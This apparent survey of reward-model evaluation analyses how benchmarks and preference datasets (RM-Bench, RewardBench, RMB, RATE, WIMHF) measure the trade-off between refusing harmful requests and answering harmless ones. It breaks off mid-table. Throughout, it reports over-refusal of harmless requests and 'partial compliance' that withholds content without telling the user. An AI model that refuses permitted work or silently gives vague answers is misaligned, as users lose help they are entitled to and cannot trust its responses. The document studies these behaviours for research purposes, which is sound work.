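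StableLM's preference for refusing harmless requests, by contrast, persists in all three columns. It also appeared in RewardBench, so it is more likely to be a real feature of the model. Skywork's scores barely change.

RewardBench protects less well against this problem. Lambert and colleagues designed it so that the right responses are about as long as the wrong ones or shorter, but they did not vary the style of a response without changing its content.

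In RM-Bench, the two responses to each should-refuse prompt also come from different models. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote the refusal, and a version of Llama 3.1 without safety restrictions wrote the harmful answer. A reward model that simply preferred GPT-4o's writing would therefore do well on these prompts without recognising any harm. On should-respond prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the answer and the refusal.

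The unwanted refusals also have a recognisable opening, because Liu and colleagues generated them with an over-cautious instruction that told GPT-4o to start every refusal with the same apology. A reward model could therefore do well on the should-respond prompts just by scoring responses with that apology lower.

### Training data and the starting model both affect the leaning

RM-Bench includes four classifier reward models built on the same base model but trained on different preference datasets of 60,000 examples each. When the responses had the same style, the model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data was right on 90.1 percent of should-refuse prompts and 67.3 percent of should-respond prompts. The model trained on data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange was right on 49.2 and 89.2 percent, respectively. The measure of leaning, c, was −0.4 for the model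 trained on Anthropic's data and +0.6 for the one trained on Stack Exchange data.

This fits the content of the two datasets. Anthropic's includes many attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, while Stack Exchange users mainly judge whether an answer is useful. But the model trained on Anthropic's data also separated harmful from harmless requests better, with a d′ of 1.7 against 1.2 for the Stack Exchange model. The training data therefore seems to have affected both how well each model detects harm and how readily it favours refusal.

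RewardBench reports safety scores of 74.3 and 61.0 for two versions of the assistant Zephyr-7B that differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data. Lambert and colleagues attribute the gap to the removal of refusals from that data. A developer can thus change how a reward model treats refusals without rewriting any labeling instructions.

The model that developers start from also matters. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from different starting models on the same combined preference data. On their safety test, the best reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 89.6 percent, and the best one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 79.8 percent. So when a reward model departs from its written rule, the cause may be the earlier training of the model it was built on rather than the labels.

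### Does skill at judging help come at the expense of skill at judging harm?

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) measures how well reward models judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, whereas the tests so far look at how a reward model chooses between a refusal and an answer. It uses requests from real users and has more than 18,000 preference pairs covering 37 helpfulness scenarios and 12 harmlessness scenarios. GPT-4 graded every response on a five-point scale, so a harmlessness pair can compare either a refusal with a harmful answer or two harmless responses of different quality.

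Zhou and colleagues ranked the top 10 models separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.57, and they concluded that it is hard for a reward model to be competitive at both. Among the models that output a single score, Eurus-RM-7B was best at judging helpfulness but average on harmlessness, while Starling-RM-34B was best on harmlessness but moderate on helpfulness.

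A correlation of −0.57 among ten models is weak evidence for a general trade-off, because it could easily arise by chance. Choosing only the best models also tends to create a negative correlation, since a model that is poor at one task can only reach the top ten by being very good at the other.

Across all 19 models that Zhou and colleagues list, however, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings on pairwise comparisons have a correlation of about +0.7, so models that judge helpfulness well usually judge harmlessness well too. Among the first ten models on the leaderboard, the correlation is about +0.1. Those ten show a clear trade-off only in a harder version of the test, in which the model has to rank the best response above several others at once.

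An AI model acting as the judge can also score low on harmlessness because its own safety policy sometimes leads it to give a neutral verdict on harmful material. The benchmark counts this verdict against the model, but the verdict is little evidence of how the model would rank a helpful response against a harmless one.

The scores also varied widely by type of harm. The leading models tended to do well on nonviolent crime and specialised advice. On sexual content, some got more than 70 percent right and others did worse than chance. All were generally weak on privacy and intellectual property. These differences are another reason to report a priority rule for particular kinds of harm instead of for harm in general.

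### RewardBench 2 is harder but tests only one side

RewardBench 2 lowers the score from random guessing to 25 percent by giving the reward model four responses to each prompt, only one of which is right. Its safety section uses 450 prompts based on CoCoNot, a 2024 dataset about when assistants should decline a request. For each prompt, Malik and colleagues combined one response that declines with three that comply, and checked every example by hand. The reward model is right only if it scores the refusal above all three other responses.

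This format is stricter than a single comparison. A model that preferred the refusal in 90 percent of individual comparisons would be right on 73 percent of the prompts if the three comparisons were independent. Responses to the same prompt have much in common, so the actual drop would probably be smaller.

Reward models from 2025 still did well. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.7 percent on safety. Among general AI models used as judges, Claude Opus 4 scored 89.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.1 percent.

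In RewardBench 2's safety test, the right response always declines, so a reward model that preferred every refusal would score 100 percent. The benchmark reports one safety figure per model and no matching figure for harmless requests. Its scores can show that a reward model puts too little weight on harm, but they can't show over-refusal. An auditor can't calculate d′ or c from them, so RewardBench 2 provides less information about the priority rule than the original RewardBench did.

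For some older models, RM-Bench results can help check whether a high safety score comes from favoring refusals for every request. The first Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, scored 93.3 percent on safety in RewardBench 2. Its accuracy on harmless requests in RM-Bench was 93.4 percent when the compared responses had matching styles, so its safety score does not come from always favoring refusals. Its 2025 successor scored 96.7 percent on safety, but it needs the same check before that score can count as evidence of good balance.

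### Do the scores predict how the assistant will behave?

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether a reward model's benchmark scores predict the results of using it to train an assistant or select its responses.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, in 2024, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when used in training. Liu and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of four reward models with the performance of policies trained on them, and found a correlation of 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench. Neither correlation was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Liu and colleagues included two safety tests but combined them with tests of mathematics and programming, so the correlation does not isolate safety.

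Malik and colleagues found a much closer relationship for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Across 113 reward models, the average RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with average performance on other tasks covering mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. None of those tasks tested whether the selected responses refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones, so the result doesn't show that a leaning found in an audit will carry over to the assistant.

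The relationship was weaker in tests that used 17 reward models to train policies. Policies trained with very low-scoring reward models did poorly, but those trained with any decent reward model did about equally well. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model had a high score. The same reward model can therefore affect different assistants differently, so a developer who wants to know how an assistant treats harmful requests has to test the assistant as well as the reward model.

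### Whose judgement decides the right answer?

All these scores depend on someone's decision about which requests an assistant should refuse. Zhou and colleagues asked three people to judge a sample of pairs, and their judgments matched RewardBench's harmlessness labels 89.1 percent of the time and RMB's 78.0 percent of the time. RMB's figure is lower partly because its pairs are harder to judge, since in some of them neither response is harmful. But people also disagreed with about one in nine of RewardBench's labels, so a model that scores 97 percent may follow the benchmark's conventions more closely than many people would.

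AI models also influence the standard. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote the right answers to harmless prompts from XSTest. Liu and colleagues removed the cases in which it refused and kept 157 prompts, so the test leaves out some of the borderline requests on which reasonable priority rules are most likely to differ.

Malik and colleagues took a conservative approach where users might disagree about what a model should do, but one of their published examples shows how hard it is to avoid contested cases. A user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the response marked correct is a refusal that warns of infection and scarring. OpenAI's rule for the final evaluation of InstructGPT could support either response, depending on how harmful the labeler thinks the guide is and whether the risk to health makes the request high-stakes. A reward model that ranks the guide first gets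 this example wrong on the benchmark, but its ranking may be consistent with the instructions its labelers received.

The mismatch between training and test can be larger. If InstructGPT's training rule is read as a strict order of priorities, a reward model that learned it perfectly would get nearly all should-refuse prompts wrong. A reward model trained only on Llama 2's safety labels could prefer to refuse harmless requests without contradicting the labelers' instructions, although this would be an error on XSTest.

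Some developers may want a low score because their AI system uses a separate classifier to block harmful outputs, which lets them design the reward model mainly for helpfulness. Lambert and colleagues say that RewardBench may not be a fair comparison for models designed for such systems, and that each classifier should be tested only on the sections it controls.

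## How do counterfactual response pairs measure what a refusal is worth?

An auditor can measure how much a reward model values refusing by scoring a counterfactual pair, which is two responses to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, only in whether they refuse. Ideally, the reward margin between them reflects the refusal alone, without the effects of length and formatting that distorted some RM-Bench results.

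Researchers can make fairly good counterfactual pairs for attributes such as tone. Refusals are harder because turning a refusal into an answer changes almost everything in the response. Auditors can partly get around this by comparing several responses that range from a flat refusal to a full answer, or by keeping the responses fixed and changing only the prompt.

### Why average scores mislead

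The simplest approach is to subtract the average score of the answers from the average score of the refusals in a large set of responses. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the naive method. It mixes the effect of refusing with the effect of everything else that differs between the two groups.

Suppose a reward model adds one point for every 100 words and neither rewards nor penalises refusals. If the refusals average 40 words and the answers average 340, refusing seems to lower the score by three points. Tone can distort the comparison in the same way, because refusals often contain an apology and answers rarely do.

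The two groups also respond to different prompts. Most refusals follow harmful requests and most answers follow harmless ones, so comparing the groups does not cancel the part of each score that depends only on the prompt, no matter how much data is collected.

Reber and colleagues instead define the quantity of interest as a causal effect. Let W be 1 if a response has some attribute, such as being a refusal, and 0 if it does not. Let Y(1) and Y(0) be two versions of a response to prompt X that differ only in that attribute. The average treatment effect is

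$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big],$$

where R is the reward model's score. The effect on the treated (ATT) is the same average taken only over responses that had the attribute to begin with, and the effect on the untreated (ATU) is the average over those that did not:

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0)) \mid W = 1\big], \qquad \text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0)) \mid W = 0\big].$$

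For refusals, the ATT mostly measures the value of refusing harmful requests, and the ATU mostly measures the value of refusing harmless ones. A well-balanced reward model should have a positive ATT and a negative ATU. Suppose they are +2 and −3. In a dataset of 100 refusals and 300 answers, the ATE is (100 × 2 − 300 × 3) / 400 = −1.75. In a dataset of 300 refusals and 100 answers, it is +0.75. The sign changes although the reward model is the same, so an auditor should report the ATT and ATU separately.

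### Rewriting a response twice

Nobody can observe both versions of a response in ordinary data, so Reber and colleagues have an AI model write the missing one. Their method, called RATE, has four steps:

1. GPT-4o rewrites a response to reverse one attribute, with an instruction to change nothing else.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the result to restore the attribute.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the auditor subtracts the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
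4. The auditor averages these differences over many responses.

The calculation compares two rewrites and leaves out the original response's score, because the rewriting model also makes unrequested changes, such as correcting spelling. If those changes add e to each rewrite's score, subtracting a rewrite's score from the original's gives the true effect minus e. Subtracting one rewrite's score from the other's cancels e, because both scores include it.

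In one example, Reber and colleagues tested whether starting a film review with a vowel changes a reward model's score, which it should not. The original review started with a vowel, was full of typos, and scored −7.6. GPT-4o removed the opening vowel but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. The vowel appears to lower the score by two points when the original is compared with the first rewrite, but it has no effect when the two rewrites are compared, because both are free of the typos.

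The effects of unrequested changes cancel out if the changes follow the same pattern whichever way the attribute changes, and if they add the same amount to the score whether or not the response has the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that, under these two assumptions, the average is unbiased and its error shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size. They don't claim that rewriting models always meet the assumptions.

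They also ran three experiments in which they knew what a correct method should find:

- **Vowels and typos.** They added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, and gradually increased the share of misspelled words. The naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further below zero, while RATE stayed close to zero.
- **Length and sentiment.** They used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, since length should hardly affect its output. They then varied the share of positive reviews that were long from 50 to 100 percent, in samples of about 9,000 reviews. The naive estimate changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly downward, and RATE did not move.
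- **Helpfulness and complexity.** In 5,148 responses from a dataset called HelpSteer, they made helpful responses increasingly likely to be complex as well. The naive estimate of helpfulness rose with this correlation, although the reward model was the same throughout. RATE stayed nearly constant.

In the real reward models tested, the naive method also estimated much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be largely an artefact of naive evaluations. That is hard to reconcile with Fein and colleagues' finding of persistent length bias in five high-quality reward models, so an auditor should measure length bias in the model being audited rather than assume it is present or absent.

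The method is cheap. Producing both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

### Why refusals are a hard case for RATE

Reber and colleagues did not test refusal as an attribute, and their examples suggest why it would be difficult. In one, GPT-4o was told to make a helpful summary of anxiety treatments unhelpful, and it wrote "There are pills and talking." When told to make this helpful again, it asked the user for more details about pills. The first rewrite had removed the detail, so the second could not recover it. The original scored 0.164, the unhelpful version 0.047 and the supposedly helpful one 0.040. RATE compares the two rewrites, so in this case it would record that helpfulness slightly lowered the score.

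Rewriting an answer as a refusal loses even more information. If GPT-4o turns a page of instructions into "I can't help with that", it has to invent a new answer in the second rewrite. The unrequested changes then depend heavily on the direction of the rewrite, which breaks the first assumption. A rewriting model with its own safety training may also decline to turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

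Another example shows how easily a rewrite can turn a non-answer into an answer. The original response said it did not understand the term "task rabbit" and asked for clarification. GPT-4o had instructions to change only the sentiment from negative to positive, but it explained the service instead. Its second rewrite was still an explanation. RATE handles this well when sentiment is the attribute being measured, because both rewrites are answers. When refusal is the attribute, an auditor has to read the rewrites and discard those that failed to change or restore it.

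The deeper objection is that a refusal leaves out the answer's content, so the two can't differ only in whether the model refuses. No rewriting method can remove this extra difference, but an auditor can reduce it by comparing responses that give different amounts of detail. A vague answer and a detailed one can have the same tone, topic and layout, so the reward margin between them better measures the value of the withheld detail.

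Alternatively, the auditor can leave both responses exactly as they are and change the prompt. Suppose the score is the sum of an amount c(x) for the prompt, an amount s(y) for the response's style, and an amount v(x, y) for how suitable the response is for that prompt. For refusal A and answer B, the change in margin from prompt x to prompt x′ is

$$m(x') - m(x) = \big[v(x',A) - v(x',B)\big] - \big[v(x,A) - v(x,B)\big].$$

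Both c and s cancel. Suppose the refusal scores one point below the car-theft answer when the user says they run a car park, but three points above it when the user says they plan to steal a car. The stated motive then accounts for the whole four-point change. The answer's greater length cannot explain the change unless the reward model values length differently for the two prompts. The comparison measures how much the value of refusing depends on the request, but it does not give that value for either request alone.

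### Five ways to respond

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied both the prompt and how fully the response answered it. They wrote 45 neutral questions and paired each with a benign and a malicious motive. For example, someone who asks how organisations prevent network intrusions might be an IT specialist protecting a company or a hacker looking for ways around its defences. GPT-4o then wrote five responses to each question, from a flat refusal to a full answer.

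The researchers first studied how people react to these responses. They recruited 480 people in the United States, who each played the benign role for four questions and the malicious role for another four. This produced 3,840 evaluations of responses to 20 of the questions. Each person saw four full answers and one example of each of the other strategies, and rated every response on several seven-point scales.

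The table shows how far the ratings for each strategy were from those for full compliance. A higher frustration score is worse.

| Strategy | What the response does | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without a reason | −3.68 | −2.36 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | −3.08 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | Declines but offers related information | −2.79 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
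| Partial compliance | Gives general information without the actionable detail or an explicit refusal | −1.42 | −0.62 | +1.11 |
| Full compliance | Answers completely | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial compliance lost less than half as much as direct refusal on every measure in the table. It did slightly better on transparency than an explained refusal, although it means withholding content without telling the user.

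People preferred full compliance even when playing someone with a malicious motive. In that role, they rated full compliance about 0.6 points more ethically appropriate than partial compliance and 1.7 points more than a direct refusal (based on adding up the coefficients in one of the study's regressions). A reward model that copied these preferences would never refuse, so user preference cannot be the standard for safety.

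The study is also a mild test of what people think about harmful requests, because the participants never judged working instructions for a real crime. The questions were neutral, the malice was role-played, and the researchers screened every response for harmful content.

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that people in the malicious role reacted more negatively to refusals than people in the benign role, but their regression does not establish this. It has 11 coefficients for only 10 combinations of strategy and motive, so many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well. The predicted rating for each combination is the same under all of these sets, and these ratings suggest that people in the malicious role were about 0.7 points more satisfied with a direct refusal than people in the benign role. Satisfaction with partial compliance was almost the same in both roles.

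### How reward models rank the five strategies

Zheng and colleagues then scored the five strategies with six reward models. Five were classifier reward models: two from Skywork, two from QRM and one from Tulu 2.5. The sixth was GPT-4o, used as a judge to rate responses from −3 to +3. Because the models use different scales, the researchers standardised each model's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

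Every question was scored with no motive, with a benign motive and with a malicious one. Another 440 questions came from CASE-Bench, a benchmark of requests that look harmful but can become harmless in context. The table gives the reported rankings.

| Questions | Context | Reward models' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral questions | Benign motive | Most favour full and partial compliance |
| Neutral questions | Malicious motive | Most favour direct and explained refusals |
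| Harmful-looking questions | With or without a motive | QRM-Gemma and Tulu put full compliance first; the others rank it lower |

For the same neutral question, most of the reward models rank the responses differently when the motive changes. For harmful-looking questions, the models differ in which response they rank first, and QRM-Gemma and Tulu still rank full compliance first when the motive is malicious.

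Scores are not comparable across contexts, even after they are standardised, because the motive is part of the prompt. Only the ranking within each context is relevant to the priority rule.

Reward models differ most clearly from users over partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues report that reward models often rank it lowest of the four refusal strategies in both sets of questions, while several rank direct refusal first when the motive is malicious. They say this partly explains why the nine AI assistants in their study rarely used partial compliance. But they also say that most reward models favour full and partial compliance for neutral questions without malice, so partial compliance is probably not undervalued equally in every context.

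A low rank for partial compliance could also be consistent with the labelers' instructions. The study defines partial compliance as a response that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, without disclosing that it omits anything. Anthropic's labelers judged honesty as well as helpfulness, so they could reasonably have marked such a response down. To separate a penalty for concealment from a penalty for giving general information, an auditor could add a sentence to the partial answer stating what it omits, then score both versions.

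### Testing a written exception cell by cell

Counterfactual pairs can also test whether a reward model follows a detailed written rule. In the final evaluation of InstructGPT, a more helpful but more harmful response could win only if it was much more helpful, only slightly more harmful, and outside any high-stakes domain. Each condition can hold or fail, which gives eight combinations to test. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on labels made under a different rule, so the test is most useful for a reward model that is supposed to follow such a rule.

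Suppose a user wants to complain about a noisy neighbour. The auditor prepares four responses:

- a polite letter that is nearly complete
- a polite but thin letter that leaves most of the work to the user
- a complete letter with one mildly rude remark
- the same complete letter with abusive insults

Each pair contains one polite letter and one rude one. Raters who don't know the test's purpose rate the complete letters one point more helpful than the nearly complete polite letter and four points more helpful than the thin one. The mild remark adds one step of harm and the insults add three. All the letters make the same factual claims, so truthfulness does not vary.

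The auditor varies the stakes by changing only the prompt. The user will pin the letter to a notice board in the low-stakes version and file it in a court case in the high-stakes version. The last column gives invented margins, each equal to the more helpful letter's score minus the less harmful letter's score.

| Help gap | Harm gap | Stakes | Choice under the rule | Invented margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
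| 4 | 1 | Low | More helpful | +2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | Low | Less harmful | −0.4 |
| 4 | 3 | Low | Less harmful | −0.4 |
| 1 | 3 | Low | Less harmful | −2.8 |
| 4 | 1 | High | Less harmful | **+1.2** |
| 1 | 1 | High | Less harmful | −1.2 |
| 4 | 3 | High | Less harmful | −2.8 |
| 1 | 3 | High | Less harmful | −5.2 |

This imaginary reward model agrees with the rule in seven of the eight cells. It disagrees on the mildly rude letter for the court case, where the rule favours the polite letter but the model's margin of +1.2 means it predicts that 77 percent of labelers would choose the rude one.

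A logistic model can show why. Let p be the predicted probability of choosing the more helpful letter, h the help gap, d the harm gap, and s the stakes, with 0 for low and 1 for high. The full model with interactions is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1h + b_2d + b_3s + b_4hd + b_5hs + b_6ds + b_7hds.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the left-hand side is simply the reward margin, so the auditor can fit the equation to the margins by ordinary regression. If an AI judge gives only a choice, the auditor has to use logistic regression on the choices and will need more pairs. For the margins in the table, the fitted equation is

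$$m = 0.8h - 1.2d - 0.8ds,$$

and all the other coefficients are zero.

Each point of extra help adds 0.8 to the margin. At low stakes, each step of extra harm subtracts 1.2, so it takes 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 points of help to offset one step of harm. At high stakes, each step subtracts 2.0, so it takes 2.5 points. The reward model therefore penalizes harm more when the stakes are high, but not enough, because a four-point gain in help still outweighs one step of harm. To prevent this, the help needed to offset one step would have to exceed four points.

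The equation also shows that the reward model weighs helpfulness against harm instead of following the written rule, even at low stakes, where all four choices are correct. If the abusive letter were five points more helpful than the polite one instead of four, its margin would be 0.8 × 5 − 1.2 × 3 = +0.4, and the reward model would prefer it. The written rule never allows this, because the abusive letter is much more harmful. An auditor should therefore add a few pairs with very large help gaps to the eight basic combinations.

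### How many pairs does the test need?

One complaint letter is not enough, since any result could come from its particular wording. The auditor needs many scenarios, each with all eight pairs. For the usual standard of an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the 5 percent significance level, the number of scenarios is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2},$$

where δ is the size of the effect in points of margin and V is its variance from one scenario to the next.

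Suppose the margins in each cell vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, or a variance of 4. To test whether harm counts for more at high stakes, the auditor compares the effect of two extra steps of harm at high and low stakes. In the example, the two effects differ by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points. The comparison combines four averages of two margins each, so V is 4 × (4/2) = 8. The formula gives 25 scenarios of eight pairs each, or 200 pairs.

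The written exception applies only when all three conditions hold, so the auditor may also want to test the three-way interaction. That comparison adds some of the eight margins and subtracts the others, which makes V equal to 32. Detecting an effect of the same size would take 98 scenarios, or 784 pairs. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many.

### How much can wording alone change the result?

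Before an auditor attributes a margin to refusal or harm, it helps to know how much rephrasing alone changes the margin. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of change. Five were changes to the prompt, such as typing errors, odd punctuation or an irrelevant web link, and five were changes to the responses, such as synonyms, translation, extra length or Markdown formatting.

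For every preference pair, the researchers calculated the probability the reward model gives to the preferred response, before and after the change. They then divided the average drop in probability by the standard deviation of the drops. To check whether the average drop could be due to chance, they randomly reversed the signs of the individual changes many times and compared the results with the observed average drop.

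On ordinary chat prompts, replacing words with synonyms significantly reduced the confidence of 20 of the 26 reward models, and translation significantly reduced the confidence of 22. The significant effects of synonyms were typically between 0.2 and 0.45 standard deviations. Translation had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations on Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, one of the models that Reber and colleagues examined, even though its developers designed it to resist several known biases. Reward models were also much less stable on RM-Bench's two safety subsets than on mathematics and programming, so wording is a particular concern in audits of refusals.

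Some of these score changes reflect more than surface features. Zang and colleagues describe the altered responses as equivalent in meaning, but they also say that synonyms and translation alter the "semantic core". A poor synonym can make a response worse, and a reward model would be right to lower its score.

Effect sizes measured as changes in predicted probability cannot be converted directly into points of reward margin. A drop in margin from 4 to 3 lowers the predicted probability by only 3 percentage points, from 98 to 95 percent, while a drop from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers it by 24 points. A model with small margins can therefore look less stable than one with large margins, even if rewording changes their margins by the same amount.

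*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to remove formatting, repetition, filler and overconfident phrases from the preferred response, leaving the prompt and the other response unchanged. It then measures how far the margin between the two responses moves and whether the edited response now scores lower than the other. During training, it gives less weight to preference pairs whose margins are sensitive to these edits.

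This raised accuracy on RM-Bench's safety section from 80.5 to 88.7 percent for a reward model built on Qwen3-4B, and from 90.2 to 91.3 percent for one built on the larger Qwen3-8B. So some of the smaller model's apparent mistakes about harm probably came from its reliance on presentation, not from the priority it gave to harm. The sensitivity also changes during training. When Liu and colleagues calculated it only once, before training, the resulting reward model did worse than one trained in the ordinary way. An auditor should therefore run this check on the finished reward model, not on an earlier version.

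The DynaCF measure needs two changes before an auditor can use it on refusals. It counts a preference as flipped whenever the edited response loses, even if the original had already lost, so the auditor should count only pairs in which the winner changes. The auditor should also tighten the editing rules for chat and safety responses, which accept an edited version that has only 55 percent of its words or word fragments in common with the original. A refusal could lose its explanation or its safe alternative and still pass.

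In the complaint-letter test, the auditor could write five wordings of each letter, keeping the content the same, and score them all. If the mildly rude letter for the court case wins by 1.2 points on average but loses in two of the five versions, the wording matters as much as the stakes do. If it wins in all five, the reward model has probably departed from the written rule.

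## What do the features of preference data say about what labelers chose?

An auditor can look for a priority rule in the labels before any reward model has learned from them. On LMArena, a website where people compare responses from two AI models, users tend to vote against refusals. In HH-RLHF, the public release of Bai and colleagues' comparisons, labelers tend to favour the response that refuses to help with violence or crime.

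A reward model trained on either dataset may not have learned the rule its labelers followed, because another feature of the responses may predict the same choices. To find out whether it did, researchers have to change the labels, retrain the reward model and measure it again. One team has done most of this with the LMArena votes.

### How WIMHF describes a dataset

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, introduced a method called WIMHF that finds patterns in preference pairs without a list of attributes to look for. It has five steps:

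1. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The researchers subtract the vector of response B from that of response A. Most of what the two responses share cancels out.
3. A sparse autoencoder breaks the difference down into a few features. This is a small neural network that has to rebuild its input from a short list of active features, so it learns features that capture the most common differences.
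4. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes in words what separates the responses, such as "refuses user's request".
5. A logistic regression estimates how well each feature predicts the label when the difference in length is held constant.

For a difference vector e, the autoencoder in the third step calculates

$$z = \text{TopK}(We), \qquad \hat e = Vz,$$

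and training adjusts the matrices W and V to make ê as close to e as possible. TopK sets all but the largest entries of z to zero. Movva and colleagues used 32 features per dataset, with an average of four active in each pair. A feature is positive if response A has more of it and negative if response B does. Researchers also train sparse autoencoders on a reward model's internal activity, but WIMHF needs only the responses and the labels.

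The feature descriptions are approximate. To check them, Movva and colleagues had a second language model judge which response in each of 300 other pairs better fit the description. They kept a feature only if these judgments correlated significantly with its activity. About 20 of the 32 features passed in an average dataset, and the mean correlation was only 0.33. They therefore recommend treating a description as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of feature values.

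### What a dataset can measure and what its labelers prefer

The first four steps show a dataset's measurable preferences, the ways its paired responses differ, without using the labels. The regression then shows the expressed preferences, the differences that predict which response labelers chose. If both responses to every harmful request were refusals, no number of labels could show how labelers rank a refusal against an answer.

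Labelers for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and several of its features concern whether a response engages with the question at all. Community Alignment's responses came from one model, which the developers told to write four answers with diverse values. None of the 31 features that WIMHF described in Community Alignment is about refusing, so its labels are poor evidence about how labelers trade helpfulness against harmlessness.

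### From a coefficient to a win rate

To express a feature's effect as a change in win rate, Movva and colleagues fit

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta D + \gamma \ell),$$

where D is 1 if response A has more of the feature and 0 if response B does, and ℓ is the difference in length. They leave out pairs in which the feature is inactive. The change in win rate is the average of

$$\sigma(\alpha + \beta + \gamma\ell) - \sigma(\alpha + \gamma\ell)$$

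over the remaining pairs.

If two responses are equally long, α = 0.64 and β = −1.28, then response A wins σ(−0.64), or 34.5 percent of the time, when it refuses and σ(0.64), or 65.5 percent, when response B refuses. The difference is −31 percentage points, the figure Movva and colleagues report for refusals on LMArena, and it means that the refusal wins roughly a third of the time. The two percentages add up to 100 because the researchers randomly swapped which response was A. A reward model that matched these votes would favour the response that doesn't refuse by a margin of about 0.64.

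The paper also gives coefficients for features measured in standard deviations. An increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e^β, although the paper says it multiplies the log-odds.

### How labelers voted on refusal and harm

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025, preprint) lists the features of all seven datasets. The table shows the features most directly related to refusal and harm. PKU-SafeRLHF is the Peking University dataset, used here in a version that combines its separate labels into one. Tulu 3 is a mixture of preference data for training assistants.

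| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate, in points | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate descriptions | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives no actionable harmful or unethical advice | +14 | 9% |
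| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 | 15% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 | 23% |

The two remaining datasets, Community Alignment and a collection of Reddit comments, have no comparable feature.

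Refusing is the strongest feature on LMArena, and it counts against a response. In PKU-SafeRLHF the strongest feature is fulfilling a harmful request, which counts against a response about as much. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore trains the reward model on contradictory labels, and the proportion of each dataset partly determines how the model prioritizes helpfulness and harmlessness.

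LMArena voters judge responses to their own requests, which may explain part of the contrast. In the role-playing study by Zheng and colleagues, people also preferred full answers when playing someone with a malicious motive.

The −31 points cover every kind of refusal, including refusals of harmless requests, which users had good reason to vote against. Movva and colleagues found that in the pairs where the feature is strongest, the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and voters almost always chose the other response. But all four examples they publish are requests for fiction, including one for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints that she ate the other passengers. Labelers with the same written rule could disagree about whether to refuse that request. The examples are weak evidence of how LMArena users would vote on working instructions for a crime.

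The feature is also broader than its description. It is active in 16 percent of pairs, while a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8 percent. If both figures come from the same set of pairs, at least 45 percent of the pairs behind the −31 points contain no explicit refusal.

Formatting may also explain some of the effect. Headings, lists and bold type raise the win rate on LMArena by 19 points, and refusals seldom have them. The regression holds length constant but tests one feature at a time, so it does not separate the effect of refusing from that of plain formatting. Voters' preference against responses that avoid sexual content is better isolated, because it remained when the researchers controlled for the refusal feature and when they removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

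These votes are consistent with the RM-Bench results for the Tulu 2.5 reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. That model leaned toward answering when the two responses had the same style, and its preference changed sharply with the formatting. The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the votes caused the model's preferences, and the model was trained on an earlier release of the data.

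### What the harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF contain

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) checked by hand what labelers were choosing between. They read 400 conversations from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF to develop three categories, then applied them to a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 preferred responses. The preferred response is the one the labeler did not pick as more harmful.

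| Category | What the preferred response does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
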